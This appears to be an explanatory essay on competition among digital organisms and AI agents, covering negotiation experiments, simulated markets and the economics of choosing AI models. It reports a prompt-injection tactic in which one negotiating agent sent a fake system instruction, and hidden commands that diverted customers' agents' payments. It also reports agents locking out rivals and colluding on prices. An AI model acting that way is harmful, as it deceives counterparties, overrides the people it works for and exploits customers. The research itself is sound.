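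The biologist Thomas Ray argued in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that evolving computer code should be able to reach any level of complexity. In his simulation, Tierra, programs in a shared computer memory copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for processing time and space. Their common ancestor had 80 instructions (Ray 1995). The University of Delaware's Messenger reported that shorter programs soon appeared, and that the shortest, with 22 instructions, reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Some longer programs also appeared, including one with more than 23,000 instructions, but they quickly died out.

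Some of the short programs were parasites. According to Ray (1996), they had lost almost half their code and used the copying instructions of neighbouring programs. With about half as much to copy, they reproduced almost twice as fast as their hosts, but could not reproduce without them. Some hosts then evolved immunity, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Parasites can therefore create a need for more complex hosts. *How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life* (2019) notes the same effect in other models of evolution.

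### Random traders in an efficient market

Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder showed in 1993 that the rules of a market can make up for a lack of intelligence in its traders. Their "zero-intelligence" programs made random bids and offers, except that no buyer could pay more than an item was worth to it and no seller could accept less than the item cost. The programs achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade, about as much as human traders did, but considerably less when this restriction was removed.

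Suppose an item is worth $10 to a buyer and costs a seller $6. A sale at any price in between creates a total gain of $4, and the price only determines how they share it. If the price is random, each gets $2 on average. A shrewd seller who held out for $9 would get $3 of the $4 without making the market any less efficient. Gode and Sunder's result about the market as a whole therefore does not imply that random traders would survive in competition with cleverer ones.

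### When complexity evolves

Avida, a simulation that came after Tierra, gives each program private memory, as Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Digital Red Queen*. This stops programs from running their neighbours' code the way Tierra's parasites did. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Richard Lenski and colleagues gave Avida's programs extra processing time for performing logical operations, and more time for harder ones. The hardest was comparing two numbers digit by digit and reporting where they matched.

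Programs that could perform the most difficult operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when Lenski and colleagues also rewarded simpler operations, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only the most difficult one. The simpler operations gave programs parts that they could later combine, and the rewards kept those parts in the population until then.

Avida also gave programs basic processing time in proportion to their length, so a program with twice as many instructions to copy got twice as much time to copy them. In Spiegelman's test tubes, longer molecules took longer to copy, so a molecule that kept a useful but unrewarded gene would have fallen behind.

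Opponents can also create pressure for new abilities. Kumar and colleagues used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. According to *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark that includes the game, a program is out when all its processes have stopped, and the round is a draw if no program is out by the time limit. Kumar and colleagues' model wrote and modified the programs, and simulated battles determined which ones survived.

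Researchers evolved a separate program to beat each of 294 programs written by people. As a group, the evolved programs beat or drew with 96.3% of the human-written ones, but each evolved program alone could beat or draw with only 27.9% on average.

The researchers then evolved programs in rounds, with each new program competing against the winners of all earlier rounds. Later programs did better against human-written opponents they had not faced before, and one beat 80% of them. Training against many past winners, rather than only the latest, also led to 77% fewer cases of three programs beating each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

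A program does not have to be especially complex to beat many opponents. In this experiment, the best programs tended to start many processes at once, so an opponent had to stop all of them to win. Using a larger language model to write the programs made no significant difference in early tests. The programs improved mainly because they faced a wider range of opponents.

### What separates the cases

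These contests differ in whether they penalized complexity. Extra length slowed copying in Spiegelman's test tubes and in Tierra, and the winners became shorter. Axelrod's tournaments did not penalize complicated programs, which makes Tit for Tat's victories more impressive and those of the trained strategies less so.

It also matters whether the environment supplied what the simple competitor lacked. The RNA needed the researchers' enzyme, Tierra's parasites needed hosts, and the copiers needed innovators. When a simple strategy depends on other competitors, it can undermine its own success by becoming too common. If parasites crowd out their hosts, fewer programs are left to copy the parasites. Simple and complex competitors may then coexist, as they did in Tierra.

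Sophisticated strategies did best when opponents were varied or moves sometimes went wrong, if they could also cooperate with copies of themselves. Variety alone did not produce complex abilities in Avida, where programs also needed rewards for intermediate steps. A market may provide such rewards if customers pay for each improvement in an AI agent.

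## Do stronger AI agents beat weaker ones when they compete?

The programs in Axelrod's tournaments and in Core War followed fixed code. AI agents built on language models can bargain in ordinary English, and their owners can choose between stronger and weaker models at different prices. A stronger agent may win a negotiation and still earn too little to cover its extra cost. Its gain may also be the other side's loss, leaving the two no better off in total.

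### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees in December 2025. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each employee had a budget of $100, and their answers went into the system prompt of the agent that represented them. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

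Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Participants did not know how the runs differed or which run's deals would actually be carried out.

In the mixed runs, people with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than people with a Haiku agent. Anthropic also compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two runs. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was only $12. In one case, the same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. The agents chose whom to deal with, so some of the advantage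 may have come from finding better trading partners rather than from better haggling.

Any money an Opus seller gains on the price comes from the buyer. If both sides use Opus, the two effects nearly cancel, and the price is about 23 cents higher than between two Haiku agents. The additional deals could still benefit the group if they would not otherwise have happened. However, the all-Opus run that decided the real exchanges produced 186 deals, while the other three runs averaged 199. In the mixed runs, Opus agents may have made deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made.

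### An advantage that users do not notice

Afterwards, participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce.

Selection favours a trait only if it affects which variants people keep and copy. Someone whose agent sells a bike for $38 cannot know that another agent would have got $65. Participants also made only about five deals each in the run that counted, too few to learn much from experience. If the prices of comparable goods vary with a standard deviation of $15, a user would need about 500 deals with each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $2.68. If Haiku is cheaper to run, users who judge by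 their own experience could reasonably switch to it, even though it would get them worse prices on average.

A company that makes thousands of sales could detect the difference, and a marketplace could publish average prices for each model. The stronger agent might therefore spread among large traders but not among households. An advantage that nobody notices can also spread if owners without it go out of business, since Alchian's surviving firms did not need to know why they were profitable. This doesn't apply to households, which aren't driven out of business by getting a poor price for a bicycle.

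### Strength and bargaining style

Project Deal compared two models from one company. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) covers 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each negotiation, the buyer knew something about demand for a product that the seller did not, and the two had to agree on a quantity and a payment.

Stronger models negotiated deals with a higher joint profit. The most capable group achieved 98.9% of the largest possible joint profit, compared with 91.0% for the least capable group. The least capable models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the most capable never did. The most capable models took slightly longer, averaging 3.25 rounds of offers instead of 2.75. On these averages, each extra round would have to reduce a deal's value by about 15% before the weaker models' quicker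 deals were worth more.

Capability was a poor predictor of which agent got the larger share of the profit. It helped a little among OpenAI's models. As buyers facing the same seller, GPT-5.2 got 37.9% of the profit and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. The pattern did not hold between companies. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept only 27% when it sold to the other companies' strongest models, while Google's Gemini kept 48%. The biggest influence on shares was how patient each side was said to be, which a firm can set in its agent's prompt at no cost.

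Agents may also fail to use what they know about their opponents. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents could mostly tell what the other side wanted but did not reliably use this to get better terms. Robalino and Robson's sophisticated players won because they acted on what they knew about others' preferences. An agent that infers those preferences but doesn't use them when bargaining does the extra reasoning for little benefit.

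A narrower program can beat a general model. *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, several leading language models and custom-built agents that explicitly calculated probabilities. The custom agents gained the most, even though the other players often rejected their aggressive proposals.

### Warmth, dominance and technique

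An agent's instructions can matter even when the model stays the same. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition in which 278 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents that all used the same model. The agents completed 180,098 negotiations over things such as the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The researchers then had a language model rate each prompt for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests).

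Warm agents earned less per deal than cold agents but did better overall because they reached agreement more often. Dominant agents gained more from each deal but ended more negotiations without one. Suppose a warm agent closes 80% of its negotiations and makes $10 on each deal, while a dominant agent closes 60% and makes $12. The warm agent averages $8.00 per negotiation and the dominant one $7.20, so an owner who compared only completed deals would pick the agent that earns less overall.

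Some prompts combined the two traits. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called Therapist 2.0, instructed to build rapport and then use everything it learned to get the best terms. It did well both at reaching deals and at profiting from them. A purely ruthless agent, The Art of the Deal, did poorly because other agents kept walking away. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, the researcher Jared Curhan cautions that warmth may matter less when one side has no other options.

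The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for each negotiation by working out its goals, its priorities and when to walk away. It reached agreement 81% of the time, and its opponents tended to be satisfied. Another entry, Inject+Voss, sent its opponents a fake system instruction asking them to list their offers from opening to final. It gained more for itself than almost any other agent, but its opponents' satisfaction ratings were in the lowest 4%. Its success also depended on opponents obeying the fake instruction, so the tactic could stop working once developers train their models to ignore such messages.

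In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect on whether items sold or at what price. Anthropic had far fewer negotiations, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Project Deal's participants also gave their instructions in interviews of less than ten minutes, whereas the competitors had time to test and revise their prompts.

### Does a fast offer beat a better one?

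In Project Deal and the MIT competition, agents could lose by pushing too hard. They could also lose by answering too slowly. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Microsoft's simulated market, where customers' agents order from the agents of restaurants and building contractors. The customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60–100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third.

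The least extreme result came from GPT-4.1 when it hired contractors. It chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. At those rates, a seller that always answers third must make $45 per sale to earn as much as one that always answers first and makes $10 per sale. A seller's agent that thinks for longer to write a better proposal could lose most of its business to an agent that quickly writes a mediocre one.

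These rates do not measure how much better a late proposal has to be to win, and a customer with several equally good offers loses nothing by taking the first. But when a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents often settled for poor early proposals.

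Stronger models were much better at resisting deception. Some of the simulated businesses advertised false awards or hid commands to customers' agents in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored nearly all of these tricks, while hidden commands often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send every payment to the dishonest business. But in some tests Sonnet 4.5 always took the first proposal, so it could still end up with a bad deal. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more willing to wait and compare proposals.

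### Does the winner earn back its cost?

The results so far leave out what the agents cost to run. By the Project Deal estimates, someone who uses Opus instead of Haiku as their agent gains about $13 from better prices over five deals. Upgrading is worthwhile if the additional computing costs less than that and the other side still uses Haiku. If everyone upgrades, the price advantage nearly disappears, but everyone still pays for the stronger model.

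*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports both profits and computing costs. In the simulation, a language model sells to 24 customers whose preferences it has to discover. In each of about 79 rounds, it chooses a product and a price for each customer, competing with three simple programs that adjust their prices by fixed rules.

Claude Opus 4.6 made the largest profit, $2,976 on its best setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 78% of the sales, compared with 68% for Opus, but charged less and made $2,614. The computing for one run cost about $890 with Opus and $186 with Gemini, which leaves Gemini with about $2,430 and Opus with at most about $2,090. However, the sales are simulated and their size is arbitrary. If each sale were worth several times as much, Opus's larger profit could outweigh its computing bill. The difference in profit before computing costs was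 also small enough to be due to chance, while the difference in computing costs was not.

Thompson sampling, a far simpler seller, made $1,426, beating six of the eleven language models on their basic settings. This statistical method from 1933 tries different offers and gradually favours the ones that win, and it needs hardly any computing. Newer models were not always better sellers. With extended thinking switched off, Opus 4.7 made $1,001, compared with $2,769 for the older Opus 4.6.

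Partway through the simulation, half the customers changed their preferences without warning. GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had improved fastest before the change, but afterwards their success rate with those customers stayed about 19 percentage points below its earlier peak. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered fully. The models that were slower to recover usually noticed they were losing sales, but then stuck to one new explanation. A short trial in a stable market could therefore lead a buyer to choose the agent that copes worst with change.

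Ahmed and colleagues tested each model separately against the same programs, so their results do not show which model would win if the models competed directly. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, but Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Haggling is only a small part of such a contest. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player version as a test of long-term reliability, in which an agent has to manage stock, prices, suppliers and daily fees without losing track.

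### When longer reasoning hurts

In the market that Ahmed and colleagues simulated, agents usually made more money when they reasoned longer. GPT-5.4 made $266 with no reasoning and $1,936 on its high setting. On the high setting, it lost far fewer sales that it could have won at a profit. The total it gave up by charging too little rose from $3,054 to $5,058, but it also made about twice as many sales, so the amount it gave up per sale fell from roughly $4.50 to roughly $3.50.

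There is less evidence that reasoning itself does harm. Liang and Xu cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues in which models decided how much stock to order. The more capable models overthought the problem and made less rational choices, which Liu and colleagues called a "paradox of intelligence".

Longer reasoning can also hurt an agent because of what other agents are doing. A seller that deliberates may lose to one that answers at once, as in Microsoft's market. If many agents reason the same way from the same information, they may also all reach the same conclusion and get in each other's way, as when every driver predicts that a side road will be empty and they all crowd onto it.

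### Competing for a shared resource

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven small language models compete for a limited number of places, such as charging points for electric cars. In each round, every agent either requests a place or holds back. If there are more requests than places, the system overloads. An agent wins the round if it requests a place and there is room, or if it holds back and the system overloads.

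The agents used recent demand to predict demand in the next round. Johnson compared several versions of the system that variously added different kinds of model, the ability to learn from past results, and a mechanism that sorted agents into groups with similar habits. The most sophisticated versions overloaded more often than the simplest one when there were places for fewer than about half the agents, but they hardly ever overloaded and did better than the simplest one when places were plentiful.

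However, the simplest version had an unfair advantage. Its agents made requests at random, with a probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents. With one place and seven agents, for example, each made a request in one round out of seven. The other agents knew neither number. The table gives the chance of an overload when seven agents decide independently, either at this ideal rate or by tossing a fair coin:

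| Places | Ideal rate | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |

Coin-tossing agents also do worse than the ideal rate when places are scarce and better when they are plentiful, and the crossover again comes when there are about half as many places as agents. In Johnson's experiment, the agents that formed groups made only three or four requests a round on average, about as many as coin tosses would produce, even when more places were available. The crossover may therefore depend more on how often the agents made requests than on how sophisticated they were.

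In the scarcest setting, seven agents competed for one place. The version with groups overloaded in 92% of rounds, yet the favoured agents won 84% of the time, mostly by holding back. Since the system avoided overload in only about 8% of rounds, they must have won at least three-quarters of all rounds without getting a place. These counted as wins under the experiment's scoring, but a car that stays away from an overloaded charging point still needs charging. If other agents copied the winners and held back more, overloads would become rarer and holding back would win less often.

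Larger models did no better in a similar game. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran 43 experiments with groups of three or four commercial models and told them how many agents and places there were. Larger models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents requesting places at random, at the ideal rate, would have overloaded it in about 26% of rounds with three agents and one place, or 31% with four agents and two places. The runs with large and small models differed in other ways, so model size may not explain the whole gap. The larger models included GPT-4-turbo, which is now several generations old.

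### Many agents on one job

Agents that share work can also obstruct each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a turn up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Making more requests helps an agent get ahead of its rivals, but when they all do it, the system uses its capacity to handle requests.

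Copies of one model are especially likely to have the same idea at the same time. When 30 agents started building a computer game together, 18 of them independently gave their part of the project the same name. People would probably have made more varied choices, and that variety makes it less likely that everyone makes the same mistake.

Anthropic also compared several models on the game project, using groups of up to 80 agents, but none of the groups produced a good game. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes, few of which were included in the finished program. Agents running the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent worked only on its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

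Groups did better when the work was easier to divide. In a search for security flaws, 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. The group found about ten flaws per million tokens and the separate agents about three, but the separate agents had to search particular parts of the code, while the group could look anywhere. In the parts that both searched, they were about equally efficient. Using a stronger model made a larger difference, as a group of agents running the weaker Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

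Capability did not always make agents better at settling conflicts. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about the others. The agents began shutting down each other's programs or locking each other out of the system. In most groups of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 agents, one agent took control by force or the agents never settled the dispute. Agents running Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, agreed to a truce in 98% of runs. But the strongest models often locked their rivals out first, and their skill let them do it faster.

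Cooperation among agents can also harm people outside the group. In another simulation, agents competed as sellers with identical costs and gained at their customers' expense. When they could exchange private messages, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without messages, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

A group of agents sometimes makes worse decisions than a single agent with the same information. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four agents knew favored the wrong option, and the facts favoring the right one were spread among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. A company that can give one agent all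 the information would get better decisions than from a group of four, and would pay for only one agent.

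## Do buyers choose the most capable model, the cheapest or the most specialised?

The companies that pay for AI models choose among them, and their bills and usage records show which ones they keep. In 2026, these companies gave cheap models a fast-growing share of the work but still spent most of their money on more expensive ones.

### From badge of honour to price war

In the spring of 2026, heavy use of AI was a status symbol in Silicon Valley. *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) describes an internal competition at Meta that rewarded employees for using tokens. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that process tokens, said that something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 was not using $250,000 worth of them.

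By summer, companies were complaining about their bills. A consultant at Bain told O'Brien that her clients' token costs were doubling almost every other month. A company that pays $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers spends $4 million a month. In January, the dating app Tinder expected to spend about $1 million on AI that year, but by July it was spending at an annual rate of $10 million, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting. Tinder began sending some requests to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that any company can run them. The telecoms company AT&T, which processes 45 billion tokens a day, already ran about 40% of its AI work on such models and planned to reach 70% within a year.

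OpenAI started a price war that summer with its GPT-5.6 models, some of which were cheaper to run. On 22 September, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*). OpenAI said that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna halved costs for its top business customers, and Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. The day before, xAI had launched a model that it promoted on price, and it lost much of its price advantage within 24 hours (Mills, 2026, *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*).

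Payment data show the same change. Fortune (2026) reports figures from Ramp, a platform companies use to manage spending. The average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents by early September. The share of usage going to frontier models, the most capable available at the time, fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. The 1% of companies that spent the most cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10% in August.

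### Shares of tokens and shares of spending

Vercel, which sells developers access to many models through one gateway, publishes monthly figures on tokens and spending. It has a commercial interest in companies using many models, but the figures are based on its traffic rather than opinions. The June figures below come from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — July 2026* (2026), and the July figures come from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — August 2026* (2026) and Charles's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

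| | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | 32% | 61% |
| Anthropic, July | 30% | 65% |
| Open-weight models, June | 29% | Under 4% |
| Open-weight models, July | 36% | 8.6% |

Anthropic lost share of tokens in July but gained share of spending, so whether buyers seemed to be moving towards its models or away from them depends on which measure is used.

Open-weight models had only 11% of Vercel's tokens in April, but they received roughly half of the tokens added between April and July, as total volume grew about two and a half times. The volume going to other models also grew, by more than three-quarters, though their share fell from 89% to 64%. Because fitness depends on share, cheap open-weight models were gaining fitness even though the developers of more expensive models were selling far more than before.

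Some buyers were moving to more expensive models at the same time. In May, the Chinese developer DeepSeek's share of tokens rose from under 1% to 17%, but its share of spending was only about 1%, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). The average price per token rose by almost 20% despite these cheap tokens, so the average price of the other tokens must have risen by about 40%.

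The shift is larger on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between hundreds of models by changing one line of text. Open-weight models accounted for about 25% of its tokens in December 2025, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), and 69% by about the middle of 2026, according to *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz). Tunguz is an investor, but the count uses OpenRouter's public data.

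Spending on OpenRouter also shifted between the two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Across some 120,000 companies, Anthropic's share of spending on the two developers' models fell from three-quarters at the start of the year to about half in September, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI价格战升温* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal. Price was one reason, but one start-up also wanted to depend less on any single developer, and some customers disliked the safety restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5.

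OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's tokens, as Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu note in *AI Premium*. Its customers are mostly software developers who can switch easily. Big companies with negotiated contracts are largely missing, and they probably switch more slowly.

### How much do buyers care about price?

Economists measure buyers' response to price as an elasticity, the percentage change in use that goes with a 1% change in price. Estimates for AI models differ widely because they compare different things.

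*State of AI* (2026), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, finds that a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use, and concludes that developers of leading models can still charge high prices. But this estimate compares models of different quality. If expensive models are usually better, buyers will use them a lot despite the price, and the estimate will understate how much price matters.

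Demirer and colleagues compared prices for the same model at different hosting companies from day to day. A 10% lower price was associated with slightly over 10% higher token use. Some of that extra use probably came from rival hosts, so a price cut across the whole market would increase total use by less.

Mills reports that analysts at Citadel Securities and Morgan Stanley expect lower prices from the price war to raise total spending on AI, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. For that to happen, use must grow by a larger percentage than prices fall. Demirer and colleagues' estimate suggests that this is unlikely in the short run. Spending did rise as prices fell in 2026, but companies were also finding new uses for AI.

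Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimated the effects of price and capability on use together, using weekly OpenRouter data and independent test scores. Among otherwise similar models, one that cost twice as much was used about 38% less. One that was a standard deviation more capable, a typical gap between a model and the average, was used about 15 times as much. On these estimates, the more capable model could cost about 50 times as much as the other and still be used equally.

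That figure is probably too high. Expensive models may have advantages that tests don't measure, such as reliability, which would hide some of the effect of price. The estimate also implies that most developers could increase their revenue by raising prices, and it is hard to explain why they haven't. If the effect of price is at the top of Zhang and colleagues' margin of error, the more capable model could cost only about 13 times as much.

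Buyers may also have become less sensitive to capability. A model one standard deviation more capable than another had about 24 times the use before May 2025, and about 13 times afterwards. Zhang and colleagues note that by then most use was concentrated in a few leading models that differed little in capability, which would give buyers less reason to choose between them on that basis.

### How quickly do buyers abandon a model?

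Zhang and colleagues followed 62 frontier models, starting four weeks after each one's launch. The typical model lost half its share of OpenRouter revenue within twelve weeks and three-quarters within twenty. After a year it had about 4% of its original share. Claude 3.5 Sonnet brought in more than 80% of revenue in early 2025, but it had only about a quarter of that share left four weeks after Anthropic released a newer version.

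The models had not become worse, since their weights stay the same. In the main estimate, newer models from rival companies took about four-fifths of the lost share, and price cuts on older models accounted for almost none of it. Zhang and colleagues also examined 277 applications and found that developers were replacing old models with newer ones, rather than losing customers to other applications. A new frontier model typically joined an application's ten most-used models within a week of arriving on OpenRouter.

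The speed depends on the task. This table gives the effect of one standard deviation of capability on a model's use, and the time a frontier model takes to lose half its share of that kind of work:

| Use | Effect of capability on use | Time to lose half its share |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | × 21 | 9 weeks |
| Technology | × 8 | 14 weeks |
| Role-play | × 9 | 29 weeks |
| Trivia | × 1.7 | 37 weeks |
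| Translation | × 6 | No decline |

A simple formula explains much of this variation:

rate of decline = θ × (1 − *s*) × *g*,

where θ measures how strongly buyers respond to capability, *s* is the model's share and *g* is how fast the capability of the models in use is growing. For programming, θ is about 3 and *g* about one standard deviation a year, which gives a decline of about 6% a week. The measured decline was about 8%. The formula was right on average across twelve uses but failed for translation, where buyers were still adopting new models for most of their first year.

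Old models can keep earning money after losing most of their share. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so a model that was still on sale a year later earned only about 8% less. If the market had grown only as fast as the leading developers' total revenue, the model would have earned 67–78% less. Developers usually stop running a model after about 16 months, when it has about 1% of its peak share.

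### How routing lets expensive and cheap models coexist

Many companies still use one model for everything. The Bain consultant told O'Brien that users often choose Claude Opus even for writing emails. Routing avoids this by sending each task to the cheapest model expected to do it well enough. It works like this:

1. A program called a router, often itself a small model, estimates what kind of task a request involves and how hard it is.
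2. The company has set a minimum quality for each kind of task, such as 98% accuracy for reading invoices.
3. The router rules out any model that it expects to fall short or answer too slowly.
4. It sends the request to the cheapest model left.
5. If the company can check the answer, the router sends failures to a stronger model and updates its estimates.

The hard part is estimating quality. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) applies the same rule to choosing among companies that host the same model. A customer can see each host's price and measure its speed, but has to judge the quality of its answers from tests or past requests. If the customer rarely notices bad answers, as Project Deal's participants failed to notice their agents' worse prices, its router will send too much work to the cheap model.

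Suppose a company has 1,000 tasks, of which 900 are easy enough for a model that costs $0.10 a task and 100 need one that costs $1.00. Using the strong model for everything would cost $1,000. Routing the easy tasks to the cheap model would reduce the total to $190, and the cheap model would account for 90% of the tasks but 47% of the spending. If it cost only $0.02 a task, its share of the spending would fall to 15%. Vercel's figures for open-weight models show a similar gap between share of work and share of spending, though it's unclear from them how much of the gap comes from routing.

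Routing keeps both models in use because each gets the tasks for which it is the cheapest adequate choice. A model gets no work if a cheaper one can do all the same tasks well enough. The strong model therefore depends on a supply of tasks too hard for the cheap one, and its revenue would fall by half if the cheap model improved enough to handle 950 of the tasks. Tinder's chief technology officer considers today's frontier models capable enough for about 90% of the company's tasks. Once open-weight models reach the same level, Tinder would have little reason to pay for more capability on those tasks.

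It is unclear how common routing is. In Microsoft Azure data up to June 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that about half of companies used only one model in a given month, and most of the others gave over 90% of their work to one model. Vercel (2026) reports that most applications with more than a million requests used at least 11 models. Large applications have the most to save from routing, and Vercel's customers have chosen a service designed for using several models.

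### Agents evolved to fit a budget

A company can also use several models within one agent. Borthwick's evolved coding agents came from a larger experiment in which an automated process could choose among nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The most expensive model cost about ten times as much per token as the cheapest.

Each run began with a simple agent that used one cheap model. In every round, the process tested three agents on a new batch of 14 or 20 problems. An AI model then read the agents' code and results and wrote a new agent to compete in the next round. The score for a batch of *n* problems was

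100/*n* × [correct answers − max(0, (*c* − τ)/λ)],

where *c* is the average cost per problem, τ is the budget and λ is the overspending that counts as one wrong answer. Suppose the budget is 10 cents, λ is one cent and an agent solves 17 of 20 problems at 12 cents each. It loses the equivalent of two answers, so it scores 75 instead of 85. Spending below the budget carries no penalty.

Borthwick entered the agents on two public leaderboards, one for data-science coding and one for finding scientific papers. The second scores agents from 0 to 1 on whether they find the right papers without including irrelevant ones. These were the highest-scoring agents of each type on 20 November 2026:

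| | Coding: score and cost per problem | Finding papers: score and cost per query |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved agent | 87.3%, 5.4 cents | 0.501, 23.2 cents |
| Agent built by specialists | 83.6%, 2.8 cents | 0.433, 35.5 cents |
| General-purpose agent | 84.9%, 24.7 cents | 0.374, $3.38 |

The Pareto frontier of a leaderboard consists of the agents that no rival beats on both score and cost. Borthwick's agents held all five places on the paper-finding frontier and six of the seven on the coding frontier. The specialist-built coding agent in the table held the other.

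The best paper-finding agent used an expensive model to plan the search, a cheap one to grade hundreds of papers and a mid-priced one to check the best. Borthwick repeated the run with only one model available. The cheap model alone scored 0.493 and the mid-priced one 0.459, compared with 0.510 when the agent could use the full range of models. The same AI judge scored all three runs. The cheap model did better than the mid-priced one partly because it could grade up to 930 papers per query instead of 212. But there was only one run of each setup, and the small gap between 0.510 and 0.493 could be due to chance.

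Agents with low budgets did not always use the cheapest model. The coding agent that cost 0.2 cents a problem made a single call to GPT-5.4, although the much cheaper GPT-5.4 mini was available. In the four runs that Borthwick examined in detail, the agents became more accurate and more expensive at every stage, because the scoring rule gave no credit for spending less than the budget allowed.

The judge was a weakness of the paper-finding test. An AI model scored most answers using passages the agents supplied, and in an early run the agents could raise their scores by supplying longer passages. Borthwick then limited the passages' length. The agents are also suited to one task and one set of models and prices, and Borthwick does not claim they would work elsewhere.

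### Specialised against general models

The first argument for small specialised models is that they cost less. *RouterArena* (2025) reports that one hosting company charged $0.10 per million tokens in 2025 for models with up to 4 billion weights, and $1.80 for those with 80–110 billion. A small model cannot store as much knowledge as a large one, but a company that uses a model only to sort insurance claims does not need it to store facts about medieval history.

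*Beyond Questions* (2026) tested the factual knowledge of 20 models and found that the more expensive ones usually scored higher. But a cheap model is not necessarily narrow. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.340 at $0.42 per million output tokens, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.213 at $5.00.

机器之心 reports that open-weight models tuned on a company's own data can match or beat closed models on some tasks. This fits the theory, but the claim is general and the news report gives no test scores.

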